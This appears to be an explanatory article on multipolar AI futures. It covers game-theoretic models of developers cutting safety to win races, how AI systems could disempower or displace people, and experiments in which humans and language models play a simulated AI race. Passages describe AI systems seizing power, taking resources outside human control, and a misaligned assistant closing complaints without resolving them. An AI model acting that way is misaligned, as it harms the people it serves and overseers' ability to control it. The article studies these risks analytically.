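# Multipolar AI scenarios: how competition among AI developers and AI systems could push aside human welfare

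## What a multipolar AI scenario is and how competition could harm people

A multipolar AI scenario is a future in which several companies, states or AI systems have comparable power and none can impose its will on the others. In a unipolar scenario, one developer, state or AI system gains lasting dominance over everybody else. (A developer here means a company or state project that builds AI models at or near the most capable level.) Worries about unipolar scenarios are mostly about who or what ends up in charge. The worry about multipolar scenarios is that rivals trying to keep up with one another will do things that leave most people worse off, including things that none of the rivals wanted.

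Much of this vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation. A world dictatorship would count, but so would a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everybody followed and enforced. Any of these could solve global coordination problems. Bostrom's examples of such problems include arms races, which are costly even when no war follows, and evolutionary pressures that push a population towards outcomes nobody would choose. But a bad singleton would lack the outside corrections that exist today. When a single state ruins its economy now, people leave it, competitors overtake it, and better-run countries offer a model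 for reform.

Chapter 11 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses multipolar scenarios. Katja Grace's summary for a reading group, *Superintelligence 17* (2015), says the chapter defines these as situations in which no single agent takes over the world, and adds that people might create one deliberately for safety. The chapter then considers a world where machines that can replace human workers are cheap, arrive quickly and face little regulation, while property rights stay strong. Even without a coup or a malfunction, wages in this world fall to about the price of the machine, perhaps below what a person needs to live on, and the owners of capital receive all of the income.

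Researchers disagree about whether a singleton or a multipolar future is more likely. Bostrom thought in 2005 that a singleton would probably form eventually, while Grace describes the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps the most vocal supporter of the multipolar view. The dispute already has practical consequences. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) says that much of the talk of an "AI race", and much of the original case for investing in AI companies, assumes either that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) can keep the advantage forever, or that the first such system will kill everybody.

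### Two contests

Discussions of AI competition often conflate two contests. One is the race among developers to be first or stay ahead, both before and during the arrival of very capable AI. A developer can move faster by doing less safety work. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several competing teams and finds that each has an incentive to finish first, if need be by skimping on precautions. The danger of this race is an accident in which a poorly tested system does something its developers never intended.

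The other contest is the competition among AI systems, and among the firms, agencies and armies that run on them, once such systems are in wide use. They compete for customers, computing power, energy and security. Here the harm needs no accident. Every system may work, and may do just what its owner asks, and people may still lose their jobs or their say in how things go, because an organisation that keeps people in its decisions is slower and dearer than one that does not. (The researcher Andrew Critch, in a passage that the notice of an *AI alignment reading group* reproduces, argues that such processes can persist whichever agents carry out their parts.)

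These claims need separate evidence. For example, a documented case of a company cutting its safety tests short is weak evidence about whether obedient AI systems would push people out of the economy.

Still, the race can lead into the competition. Suppose several developers race for a permanent lead and finish close together. None can shut the others out, so the world now has several very capable systems, and each owner has a large investment to recover. The obvious way to recover it is to sell the system to as many firms and governments as possible and let it handle as much of their work as it can. Customers that insist on human approval for every step fall behind those that don't. The systems that now run these organisations also lack whatever safety work the developers skipped during the race. If one developer's lead proves permanent, however, the result is a unipolar scenario.

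As of late 2026, the leading AI developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and others in the United States and China are trying to catch up. Their systems already act as agents. A user sets a goal, and the system plans the steps, writes and runs software, and operates other programs without a person choosing each action. AI was acting in the world before these systems existed. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, a 2024 paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, describes AI that drove cars, traded stocks and operated military drones, either in regular use or as prototypes.

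### Four terms

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on other people, so the person causing it leaves it out of the decision. For example, a driver who joins a busy motorway thinks about her own delay but not the few seconds she adds to the journey of every car behind her.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. For example, if the front rows at a concert stand up, everybody behind them stands up too. Everyone standing is an equilibrium because anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage, even though the whole audience would see just as well, and be more comfortable, if everyone sat.

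Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its owners or users intend. If a company tells its customer-service assistant to reduce the number of open complaints, an aligned assistant resolves them, while a misaligned one marks them as closed without resolving them. Alignment is measured against the owner's intention, which can differ from the public good. If a landlord wants the highest rent the market will bear, a perfectly aligned pricing assistant will find it, and the tenants' difficulties will still be an externality. Better alignment would therefore help prevent accidents, but it would not by itself solve the problem of competition.

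Selection is the process by which systems or firms with some traits survive and spread more than others, whether or not anyone intends it. On a street with high rents, for example, the restaurants that let diners linger go out of business. Ten years later, every restaurant on the street hurries its customers, though no owner may have changed a policy.

### Why two careful developers both choose "fast"

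A simple game shows how a race can produce a result that both racers dislike. Developers A and B compete for a market worth 12 units of profit. Each can be "careful" and finish its safety tests before release, or "fast" and skip some of them. If both make the same choice, they get 6 each. If they choose differently, the fast developer gets 10 and the careful one gets 2.

Going fast also creates a risk of a serious accident, which would hurt the whole industry through lawsuits, bans and lost trust. In this example, each developer that goes fast lowers the expected payoffs of both A and B by 2. The payoffs are then as follows, with A's first in each pair.

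| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A fast | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A earns 6 by being careful and 8 by going fast (10 of the market, minus 2 for its own risk). If B goes fast, A earns 0 by being careful (2 of the market, minus 2 for B's risk) and 2 by going fast (6 minus 4). A does better by going fast in both cases, so it doesn't need to guess what B will do. The same is true for B, so both go fast and each ends up with 2, when both could have had 6. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, since a developer that went back to being careful while the other kept going fast would drop from 2 to 0. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

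When A switches to fast against a careful B, A gains 2 and B loses 6, which is an externality. The table leaves out the public. Suppose the risk from each fast developer adds a loss of 5 for the public. The total for the world is then 12 if both developers are careful and minus 6 if both are fast, but neither developer has a reason to consider that total.

The result depends on how much of the risk a developer bears itself. By going fast, a developer gains 4 units of market whatever its rival does, and loses 2 from the risk it creates. The dilemma holds for any such loss between 0 and 4. Above 4, perhaps because courts make developers pay for more of the harm, each developer prefers to be careful even without an agreement. A promise to be careful would not resolve the dilemma, because either developer would still gain 2 by breaking it. A rule binding both developers would work by removing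 the option to go fast, provided somebody could enforce it.

These numbers are invented, and whether real developers face similar payoffs is an empirical question. The payoffs would be different for a developer that cares about safety for its own sake or expects an accident to destroy it.

The same table can also describe a world where AI systems work perfectly and cause no accidents. Suppose "fast" means that a firm replaces its staff with AI systems. It undercuts its rival and wins the same 4 units of market, but the workers it dismisses stop spending money at both firms, which costs each firm 2 units. Both firms automate, and both end up poorer than if neither had.

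### Three things people could lose

Competition might cause human displacement, which can mean that most people lose their income, their influence over institutions, or the resources they need to live. One of these losses doesn't automatically bring the others. For example, people without wages may live well on dividends or public payments, and some may have a comfortable income but no influence over institutions.

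For most people to lose their income, AI must first replace human labour instead of making it more valuable. For a long time, machines have mostly made labour more valuable, and wages have risen. Grace quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects smart machines always to complement somebody. He thinks people who work well with them will grow very rich and pay others for personal services. Grace replies that once a machine can do everything a person can do, it's hard to see why anyone would pay the person more than the machine costs to run. Most people must also own too little capital to live on, and receive too little through taxes or charity to make up the difference.

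The other two losses concern power, a word for which Bales distinguishes two meanings. Power over somebody is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Bales calls it domination when it is illegitimate, and domination always has a victim. Power to do things can grow without harming anyone. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich, and her patients gain too. Bales shows that the argument that people will lose power because AI systems will gain it, and one party's gain in power is another's loss, switches between these meanings. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, energy and technology help with almost any goal. That reason concerns power to do things, so it takes further claims to show that people would lose out.

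Those claims are fairly demanding in the case of domination. AI systems must be strong enough to control people, yet still have something to gain from human labour or to lose from human resistance. Bales calls this range of capability the Goldilocks zone and accepts that it may not exist. Force must also work better than trade. That is harder to show in a multipolar world, and this counts in favour of having several powers, because people could ally themselves with some AI systems against others and an attacker would run a serious risk.

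Loss of influence is what Bales calls disenfranchisement, in which humans no longer shape the direction of civilisation. He argues that whether AI systems have reason to steer the world depends largely on the scope of their goals. A system whose goal reaches far into the future and needs vast resources may well have such a reason, while one that must advise on a single stock trade within the next minute does not. Disenfranchised people could still live comfortably, as in one of his cases where humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also treats permanent disempowerment as compatible with survival and prosperity, but argues that delegating decisions to machines does not by itself amount to disempowerment. People may keep the right to overrule the machines, the option of replacing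 them, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why people would lose all of these safeguards.

Bales uses "incapacitation" to mean people losing the ability to get food and shelter, form social ties and build a good life. The gravest part of this is losing the means to live. That loss doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone, because AI systems could take resources from people who are neither useful nor dangerous to them. It does require AI systems to acquire resources on a very large scale and in ways that leave less for people. A single system with an insatiable goal could do that, and so could a great many systems with modest goals, each outside human control and each taking a little.

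Bales mentions the locusts only in a footnote. His paper is about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, and he says that the combined effects of many interacting systems would need a separate paper. He considers the existing arguments for the most radical outcomes speculative. Anyone who argues from competition can drop some of his claims, notably that AI systems want power for themselves, since their owners' wish to keep up with rivals may be enough. But the argument then depends on showing that owners would keep handing over work, decisions and resources even as the damage became plain, and that voters, courts and governments would fail to stop them.

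## Why rival developers spend less on safety

Real developers can choose how much safety work to do, not just whether to be "careful" or "fast". They also differ in how good they are at building AI, and they may or may not know how far ahead their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues included all three factors in their model of an AI race, which first appeared as a technical report in 2013. Researchers have since developed several models that build on it or dispute it.

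### A race with one winner

In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

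A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so the team doesn't care who wins when e = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. A team can gain at most 1 point by dropping them all. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, that point will seldom change the result, but if they range from 0 to 0.1, the team that takes the biggest risk wins.

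Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Without this knowledge, all teams are in the same position, so they pick the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. To find the equilibrium, consider a team that cuts its safety further by a small amount ε.

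The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because the AI succeeds with probability s, and the team values its own success e more than a rival's. So the gain from the cut is εse/µ. The cost is that the team's own AI becomes more likely to fail, by ε, but this only matters if the team wins, which happens 1/n of the time. So the cost is ε/n. Teams keep cutting while the gain is larger than the cost, and stop where the two are equal:

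se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

If µ/(en) comes out above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

When µ = 1.5 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level s of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. With five teams, s falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount in both races, but a team with four rivals will probably lose anyway, so it seldom bears the consequences of its own carelessness. If enmity fell to e = 0.75, two teams would take every precaution. These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows what µ or e would be for actual AI companies.

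### Why knowing more makes this race more dangerous

Now suppose each team learns its own capability, x, but not the others'. A weak team wins only if all the others are even weaker, so it will rarely bear the risks it takes, and it cuts safety more. In equilibrium a team picks a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, this is x/2.

The most capable team still wins, but it is less careful than before. Even a team with the highest possible capability, 1.5, picks a safety level of 0.75, the same as teams without any information, and every other team picks a lower level. The stronger of two teams has a capability of 1 on average, so its safety level averages 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. In general, the chance of disaster is 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), as long as µ is below en − e + 1.

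If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap ∆ between the top two matters. The second team can overtake the leader only by setting its own safety level more than ∆ below the leader's level, s. Its payoff is then slightly less than s − ∆, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. To remove the incentive to overtake, the leader has to keep s at or below ∆/e. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

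Two teams are 0.5 apart on average when µ is 1.5, which suggests a risk of about 50%. The exact figure is 52%, because a lead of more than 1 adds no further safety. (For µ of at least e, the formula is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ). For smaller µ, the last term drops out.)

| Chance of disaster (µ = 1.5, e = 1) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 25% | 70% |
| Each team knows its own capability | 50% | 75% |
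| Every team knows all capabilities | 52% | 75% |

Teams are more careful when they know less, because each has to treat itself as a possible winner. Once they know more, weak teams realise that they have little to lose, and leaders realise when another team is right behind them. Having no information is always the safest of the three cases, but either of the other two can be the riskiest. For two teams with µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 50% with no information, 78% when each team knows only about itself, and 67% when every team knows everything.

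This result depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins, even if the lead is tiny. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models a race in which the better-placed of two players is more likely, but not certain, to win. When small leads count for less, public knowledge of capabilities usually makes the race safer than private knowledge. Players who learn that they are far apart can take fewer risks, while players who don't know where they stand keep taking them. This benefit outweighs the danger from players who learn that they are close.

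Emery and colleagues point out that AI progress can come from more computing power or from better algorithms, so no single measure of performance determines who will win. That seems right, and it makes the original result a weak argument for keeping developers uninformed about one another.

### Whether more competitors make things worse

In the Armstrong model, an extra team always increases the danger when teams know either no one's capability or everyone's, but it can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own. For example, if e is still 1 but µ is 10, so that skill matters far more than corner-cutting, the chance of disaster in the latter case is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only low-capability teams take risks here, and such a team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. Armstrong and colleagues still think encouraging teams to merge would help in most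 situations.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a different result by changing the assumption about who can cause the disaster. In this model, every player ends up with a competing product. Tighter restrictions make a product safer but weaker, and the player with the loosest restrictions determines the risk for everyone. A player who is stricter than a rival therefore weakens its own product without reducing that risk. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restriction, and whether that level can last depends only on the player who most wants to win.

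In Polborn's model, a single developer is safer than any group of rivals, and two is the most dangerous number of rivals if the players value the prize less than avoiding a catastrophe. With N players, slightly loosening restrictions raises a player's chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1)/N². This factor falls from 1/4 with two players to 4/25 with five, while a player's loss from a catastrophe shrinks much less. If a slight advantage is likely to decide the contest, every player drops to minimal restrictions, even when the prize is trivial compared with the catastrophe.

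*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, revisits the view that more firms mean more danger. In the paper's model, firms must split scarce resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed makes a firm more likely to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while investing in safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to end in catastrophe.

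When a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Spending an extra month on safety delays a firm with no rivals by only a month, but a firm with many rivals may lose the whole prize because another firm builds AGI first.

The model also has a critical market size. Below it, firms expect to gain from AGI. Above it, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe costs every firm 60, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. With three equally good firms, each expects 0.7 × 100/3 − 0.3 × 60, or about 5. With five firms, each expects 14 − 18 = −4, so all five would prefer that AGI never arrived. But a firm that drops out gives up its chance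 of the prize and can still suffer a catastrophe caused by the others, which leaves it with about −18. So it stays in. (The example keeps the risk constant. In the model itself the risk also rises with the number of firms.)

The authors think this may explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology and asking for regulation. In an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may want industry-wide rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. This is plausible, but a company might also behave this way because it wants good publicity, or rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

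Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe when the number of firms is below the critical market size and raises it when the number is above. In a small field, a firm expects to profit from AGI, so it has profits to protect, and more computing power lets it do more safety work alongside its other research. In a crowded field, AGI is a loss for the average firm, softened by the chance of winning. The rough intuition is that the risk rises there because firms use extra resources to improve that chance.

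A limit on computing power could therefore help in a crowded industry and backfire in a concentrated one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. The authors also see merit in a government-sponsored project that puts safety first, which could make private firms more cautious.

Polborn worked on both models, which disagree about the effect of the number of developers because their assumptions differ. In the 2025 model, a developer loses nothing directly by showing restraint, and a newcomer doesn't reduce what existing developers have. The 2026 model's fixed pool fits an industry whose firms compete for the same chips and engineers, but fits less well if newcomers bring new money and build their own supply. So it's reasonable to guess that fewer developers would be safer when computing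 power is scarce, but not to assume this always holds.

### When firms wait for a rival to go first

A firm can also have a reason to wait, because it can learn from a rival's release whether a technology is safe. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms over two periods. Each firm can deploy its system at once, or test it internally during the first period and then decide whether to deploy it. A firm earns a profit from a safe system and pays liability for an unsafe one. Internal tests may miss a flaw, but deployment reveals to both firms whether the system is safe, and the owner can withdraw an unsafe system without further harm. If only one firm deploys in the first period and its system proves safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market when the other joins later.

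The outcome depends on how good the tests are and how much a head start is worth. The table below applies their formulas to two sets of invented numbers. In both, a safe system brings in a total profit of 1 per period, an unsafe one brings a liability of 10, and the two firms' systems are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe. In the race case, the systems have a 10% chance of being unsafe, tests catch every unsafe system, and the early firm keeps 70% of the market. In the waiting case, the chance is 13%, tests catch three-quarters of unsafe systems, and the early firm keeps 55%.

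| One firm's expected payoff | Race case | Waiting case |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms wait | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Both firms deploy at once | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| This firm deploys, the rival waits | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| This firm waits, the rival deploys | 0.27 | 0.39 |

The race case is another prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns more by deploying at once, whether its rival waits (0.53 against 0.45) or also deploys (0.40 against 0.27), so both deploy and earn less than if they had both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. If the early firm kept only 60% of the market, each firm would deploy early only if it expected the other to, which the researchers attribute to fear of missing out.

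In the waiting case, each firm does better by letting the other deploy first (0.15 against 0.05, and 0.39 against 0.22), because it can learn from its rival's experience for free, and that experience is more reliable than its own tests. Neither deploys, although both would earn more if both did.

Similar technology can worsen either problem. When AI systems are built on the same few underlying models, one firm's failure reveals more about the other's system, which encourages waiting. But if tests are good, similarity makes it more likely that both systems will turn out safe. The firms then expect to share the market later, which makes a head start worth more and gives them a stronger reason to rush.

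A firm that waits to deploy loses profit, but waiting may still be better for the public. Choi and colleagues find that when an unsafe system would do great harm to society, it is generally best if neither firm deploys early, unless later benefits count for much more than present ones. Their model also assumes that somebody can withdraw an unsafe system in time, which is reasonable for a faulty product. But in the kind of disaster that Armstrong and colleagues have in mind, a rival's early deployment may leave nobody able to learn from it.

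### Several winners and repeated choices

The Armstrong model assumes that a losing team's AI can't harm anyone. If losing teams' AIs can cause harm, the effect on incentives depends on how the risks from different teams combine. Emery and colleagues divide a fixed total of responsibility between winner and loser, and find that shifting more of it to the loser makes the race more dangerous. This is partly because losers tend to be weak players who cut more corners on safety, and partly because each player relies on the other's precautions. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, reaches the more hopeful conclusion that if a loser's misaligned AI can also cause doom, the only equilibrium over a range of high risk levels is for both sides to pause.

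These results seem to differ because the post adds the loser's AI as another source of danger. In the Armstrong race, a team's own carelessness can hurt it only if it wins, so the expected loss from a small cut in safety is ε/n. If its AI can cause a disaster even when it loses, carelessness is riskier for the team and racing becomes less attractive. But developers would have to believe that their own AI poses this danger. A developer that thinks its own system is safe and its rival's is not will see a reason to hurry.

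*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that if one side races, the other is more likely to race too. If several developers can profit after the race, losing matters less. This would correspond to a lower e in the Armstrong model and a smaller head start in the Choi model, both of which make developers more careful.

The models also simplify by having each developer choose only once, or over just two periods. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a gradual version, in which each team lowers its safety a little, sees the others do the same, and lowers it again. But developers who interact repeatedly can also reward restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, and in some equilibria both pause. Laboratory experiments can help show whether people calculate as carefully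 as these models require. A model can also get the direction of an incentive right without showing how large it is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism and tries to estimate its strength.

### What customers and courts could change

Spending on safety doesn't always slow a developer down. Emery and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and others in which investments in safety and in research progress complement each other. Customers may also pay more for a system that does what they ask, and the developer can spend the extra income on research.

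Suppose that, after counting this income, precautions in the Armstrong model slowed a team only half as much as before. A given cut in safety would then raise a team's chance of winning by only half as much, and the equilibrium safety level would double, up to the maximum of 1. In the race without information, with µ = 1.5 and e = 1, two teams would now choose complete safety. Five teams would raise their safety level from 0.3 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to 40%.

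Customers pay for the reliability they can see. A company that buys an AI assistant soon notices if the assistant gets invoices wrong. The company would find it much harder to notice a one-in-a-thousand chance that the underlying model will help cause a disaster, and most of the damage would fall on other people. A developer could therefore improve the everyday reliability of its product while neglecting rare but severe risks.

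A reward for proven safety can also encourage developers to rush, because they earn it by deploying first. Choi and colleagues note that the early firm's larger market share can be read as a premium for safe technology, since that firm has shown that its system works while the latecomer's may still fail.

Liability addresses the harm to others more directly. In the Armstrong model, a team that causes a disaster is no worse off than if another team had caused it. If the responsible team also had to pay a penalty as large as the value of success, the safety level in the five-team race without information would rise from 0.3 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster would drop from 70% to 20%. With two teams, a penalty of a third of the value of success would be enough for complete safety.

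Choi and colleagues calculate how large the liability should be for a firm without competitors. Let D be the harm to society from an unsafe system and C the benefit to consumers from a safe one, with the firm's profit set to 1. The right liability is L = D/(1 + C). This is less than the full harm because the firm receives only part of the benefit. If consumers gain three times as much as the firm, for example, making the firm pay for all the harm would lead it to hold back systems that society would want. With a competitor, this liability is no longer sufficient, since either firm may still deploy early to get a head start.

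*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) argues that the race can stop only if developers bear the cost of ruin themselves, and derives how high their private liability must be before waiting becomes worthwhile again. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no court to make it pay. Compulsory insurance, or a deposit paid before release, would make the developer bear some of the cost in advance. Where the head start is still too tempting, Choi and colleagues see a case for direct rules based on risk assessment, such as the European Union's AI Act, to prevent premature deployment.

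## How people and language models behave in a simulated AI race

Models of AI races usually assume that each developer works out how much risk is worth taking, given what its rivals are likely to do, but real people may not reason this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this assumption by paying people recruited online to compete in a simulated AI race.

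### The rules of the race

Each participant plays a company racing against one rival. In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company one step forward, and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. Each player also earns points in that round: 1 if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player earns 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasts nine rounds on average.

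The player who has moved furthest wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie get 50 points each. But a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% cap, a winner who chose Unsafe in half of the rounds has a 30% chance of a setback. Tied players face the same kind of risk, and losers face none.

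The table shows what a player can expect to earn if both players stick to one choice throughout.

| One player's expected points | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| This player Unsafe, rival Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| This player Safe, rival Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With a 10% cap, Unsafe is the better of these two plans whatever the rival does. With the higher caps, a player does better by matching the rival's plan, and both players earn far more if they both stay safe.

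A player can also mix Safe and Unsafe choices. Even under the highest cap, 90%, a player has a strong reason to take a little risk. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with a 10% chance of a setback. This player earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe.

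### What players responded to

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often with a 90% cap than with a 60% cap, and a player's general attitude to risk to predict these choices. To measure that attitude, they asked each player to pick one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time under both caps, and their choice of gamble did not predict their choices in the race.

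Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with the 10% cap after the first results surprised them. These players chose Unsafe more often, about 64% of the time. But the groups played at different times and differed in makeup. For example, 69% of players with the 10% cap were South African, compared with 23% of those with the 60% cap. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the researchers found no significant difference between the caps.

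These results don't fit the idea that players calculate carefully. The researchers built a model in which players copy strategies that earn more. When earnings strongly influence copying, the model predicts that Unsafe choices almost vanish under the 90% cap. Its predictions are closer to the real players' behavior when earnings matter less and there is more random variation.

What did predict a player's choice was the rival's previous move. The researchers analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, starting from the second round. In their fullest analysis, a rival's Unsafe move has a coefficient of about 0.61, which means that it multiplies the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8. For example, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival would have about a 65% chance after an Unsafe one. (This applies to a player who is level with the rival and has just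 chosen Safe.)

This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, which means the researchers looked for the pattern after seeing the data. The pattern is also weaker in the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which accounts for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout. The coefficient in that analysis falls to 0.28, with a p-value of 0.057. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if chance alone were at work, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05.) Some of the apparent matching may therefore reflect these lasting differences between pairs. Still, the rival's last move is the best-supported influence in the study.

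### Does falling behind make players take risks?

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker, and it is exploratory. If the analysis accounts for each player's first-round choice, players who are behind are significantly more likely to choose Unsafe after both sides have played Safe (p = 0.048). If it doesn't, the result is not significant (p = 0.113).

The direction of the effect also depends on the player's own last move. Summing the coefficients from the analysis with the significant result gives these estimates for a player one step behind, compared with one who is level.

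| Last moves | Odds of choosing Unsafe when one step behind |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 34% higher |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | 8% higher |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | 16% lower |
| Both chose Unsafe | 19% lower |

In simpler analyses that use one effect for all four situations, players who are ahead seem slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but the difference is not significant.

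In this game, a player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, so the leader is always the player who has taken more risks so far. A habit of taking risks can therefore look like an effect of being ahead, and it can hide a real effect of being behind. An experiment could separate habit from the effect of position by giving a head start to players chosen at random.

The design also limits what the study can show about competition. Every participant had a rival, so there is no group playing alone to compare them with. And although an Unsafe choice can make the rival lose points and the prize, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. Nobody outside the race can lose anything, so the experiment doesn't test whether people would put the public at risk to get ahead. They might be more careful if strangers could get hurt, or less careful because they wouldn't suffer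 the harm themselves.

### Language models in the same race

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can play this game by reading the rules and the state of the race and replying with a move. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven models each play against copies of itself. Two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and the other five were smaller, cheaper models from OpenAI and Google.

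Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. Google's three Gemini models chose it most often, 73% to 83% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54%.

Individual models were also much more uniform than people. Pham and colleagues used a program to group races with similar sequences of moves, which produced eleven common patterns. People's races covered all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the cap was 10% and almost never when the risk was high, so its average of 33% combines two opposite policies. Playing against copies of themselves may explain some of the models' uniformity, because a model that always opens with Safe never meets a rival that opens with Unsafe.

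Players with similar averages can also behave differently. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but it was little help in predicting what GPT-5.4-nano did, even though the model's average was nearly the same as people's. Claude Sonnet 5 took far fewer risks than people did, yet its choices depended on the rival's last move about as much as people's choices did.

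A short description of the company's executive also changed the models' behaviour. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A low rate of Unsafe choices is therefore weak evidence that a model is cautious by nature. Among the human players, attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played.

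Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, but only with the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither model's rate changed steadily with the number of players, and the payoffs and the length of the instructions changed with that number too. So these results can't settle the theoretical dispute about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

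It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test only to Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model that wasn't among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. When the researchers replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, its play changed depending on which letter meant Safe. If the seven models have similar weaknesses, some of their apparent strategies may be reactions to wording.

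### Exercises in which experts play companies and governments

A two-button game leaves out most of a developer's options, such as hiring a rival's researchers, lobbying a government or working in secret. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe a richer exercise called Intelligence Rising. They draw on 43 games that three of them ran between 2020 and 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players each.

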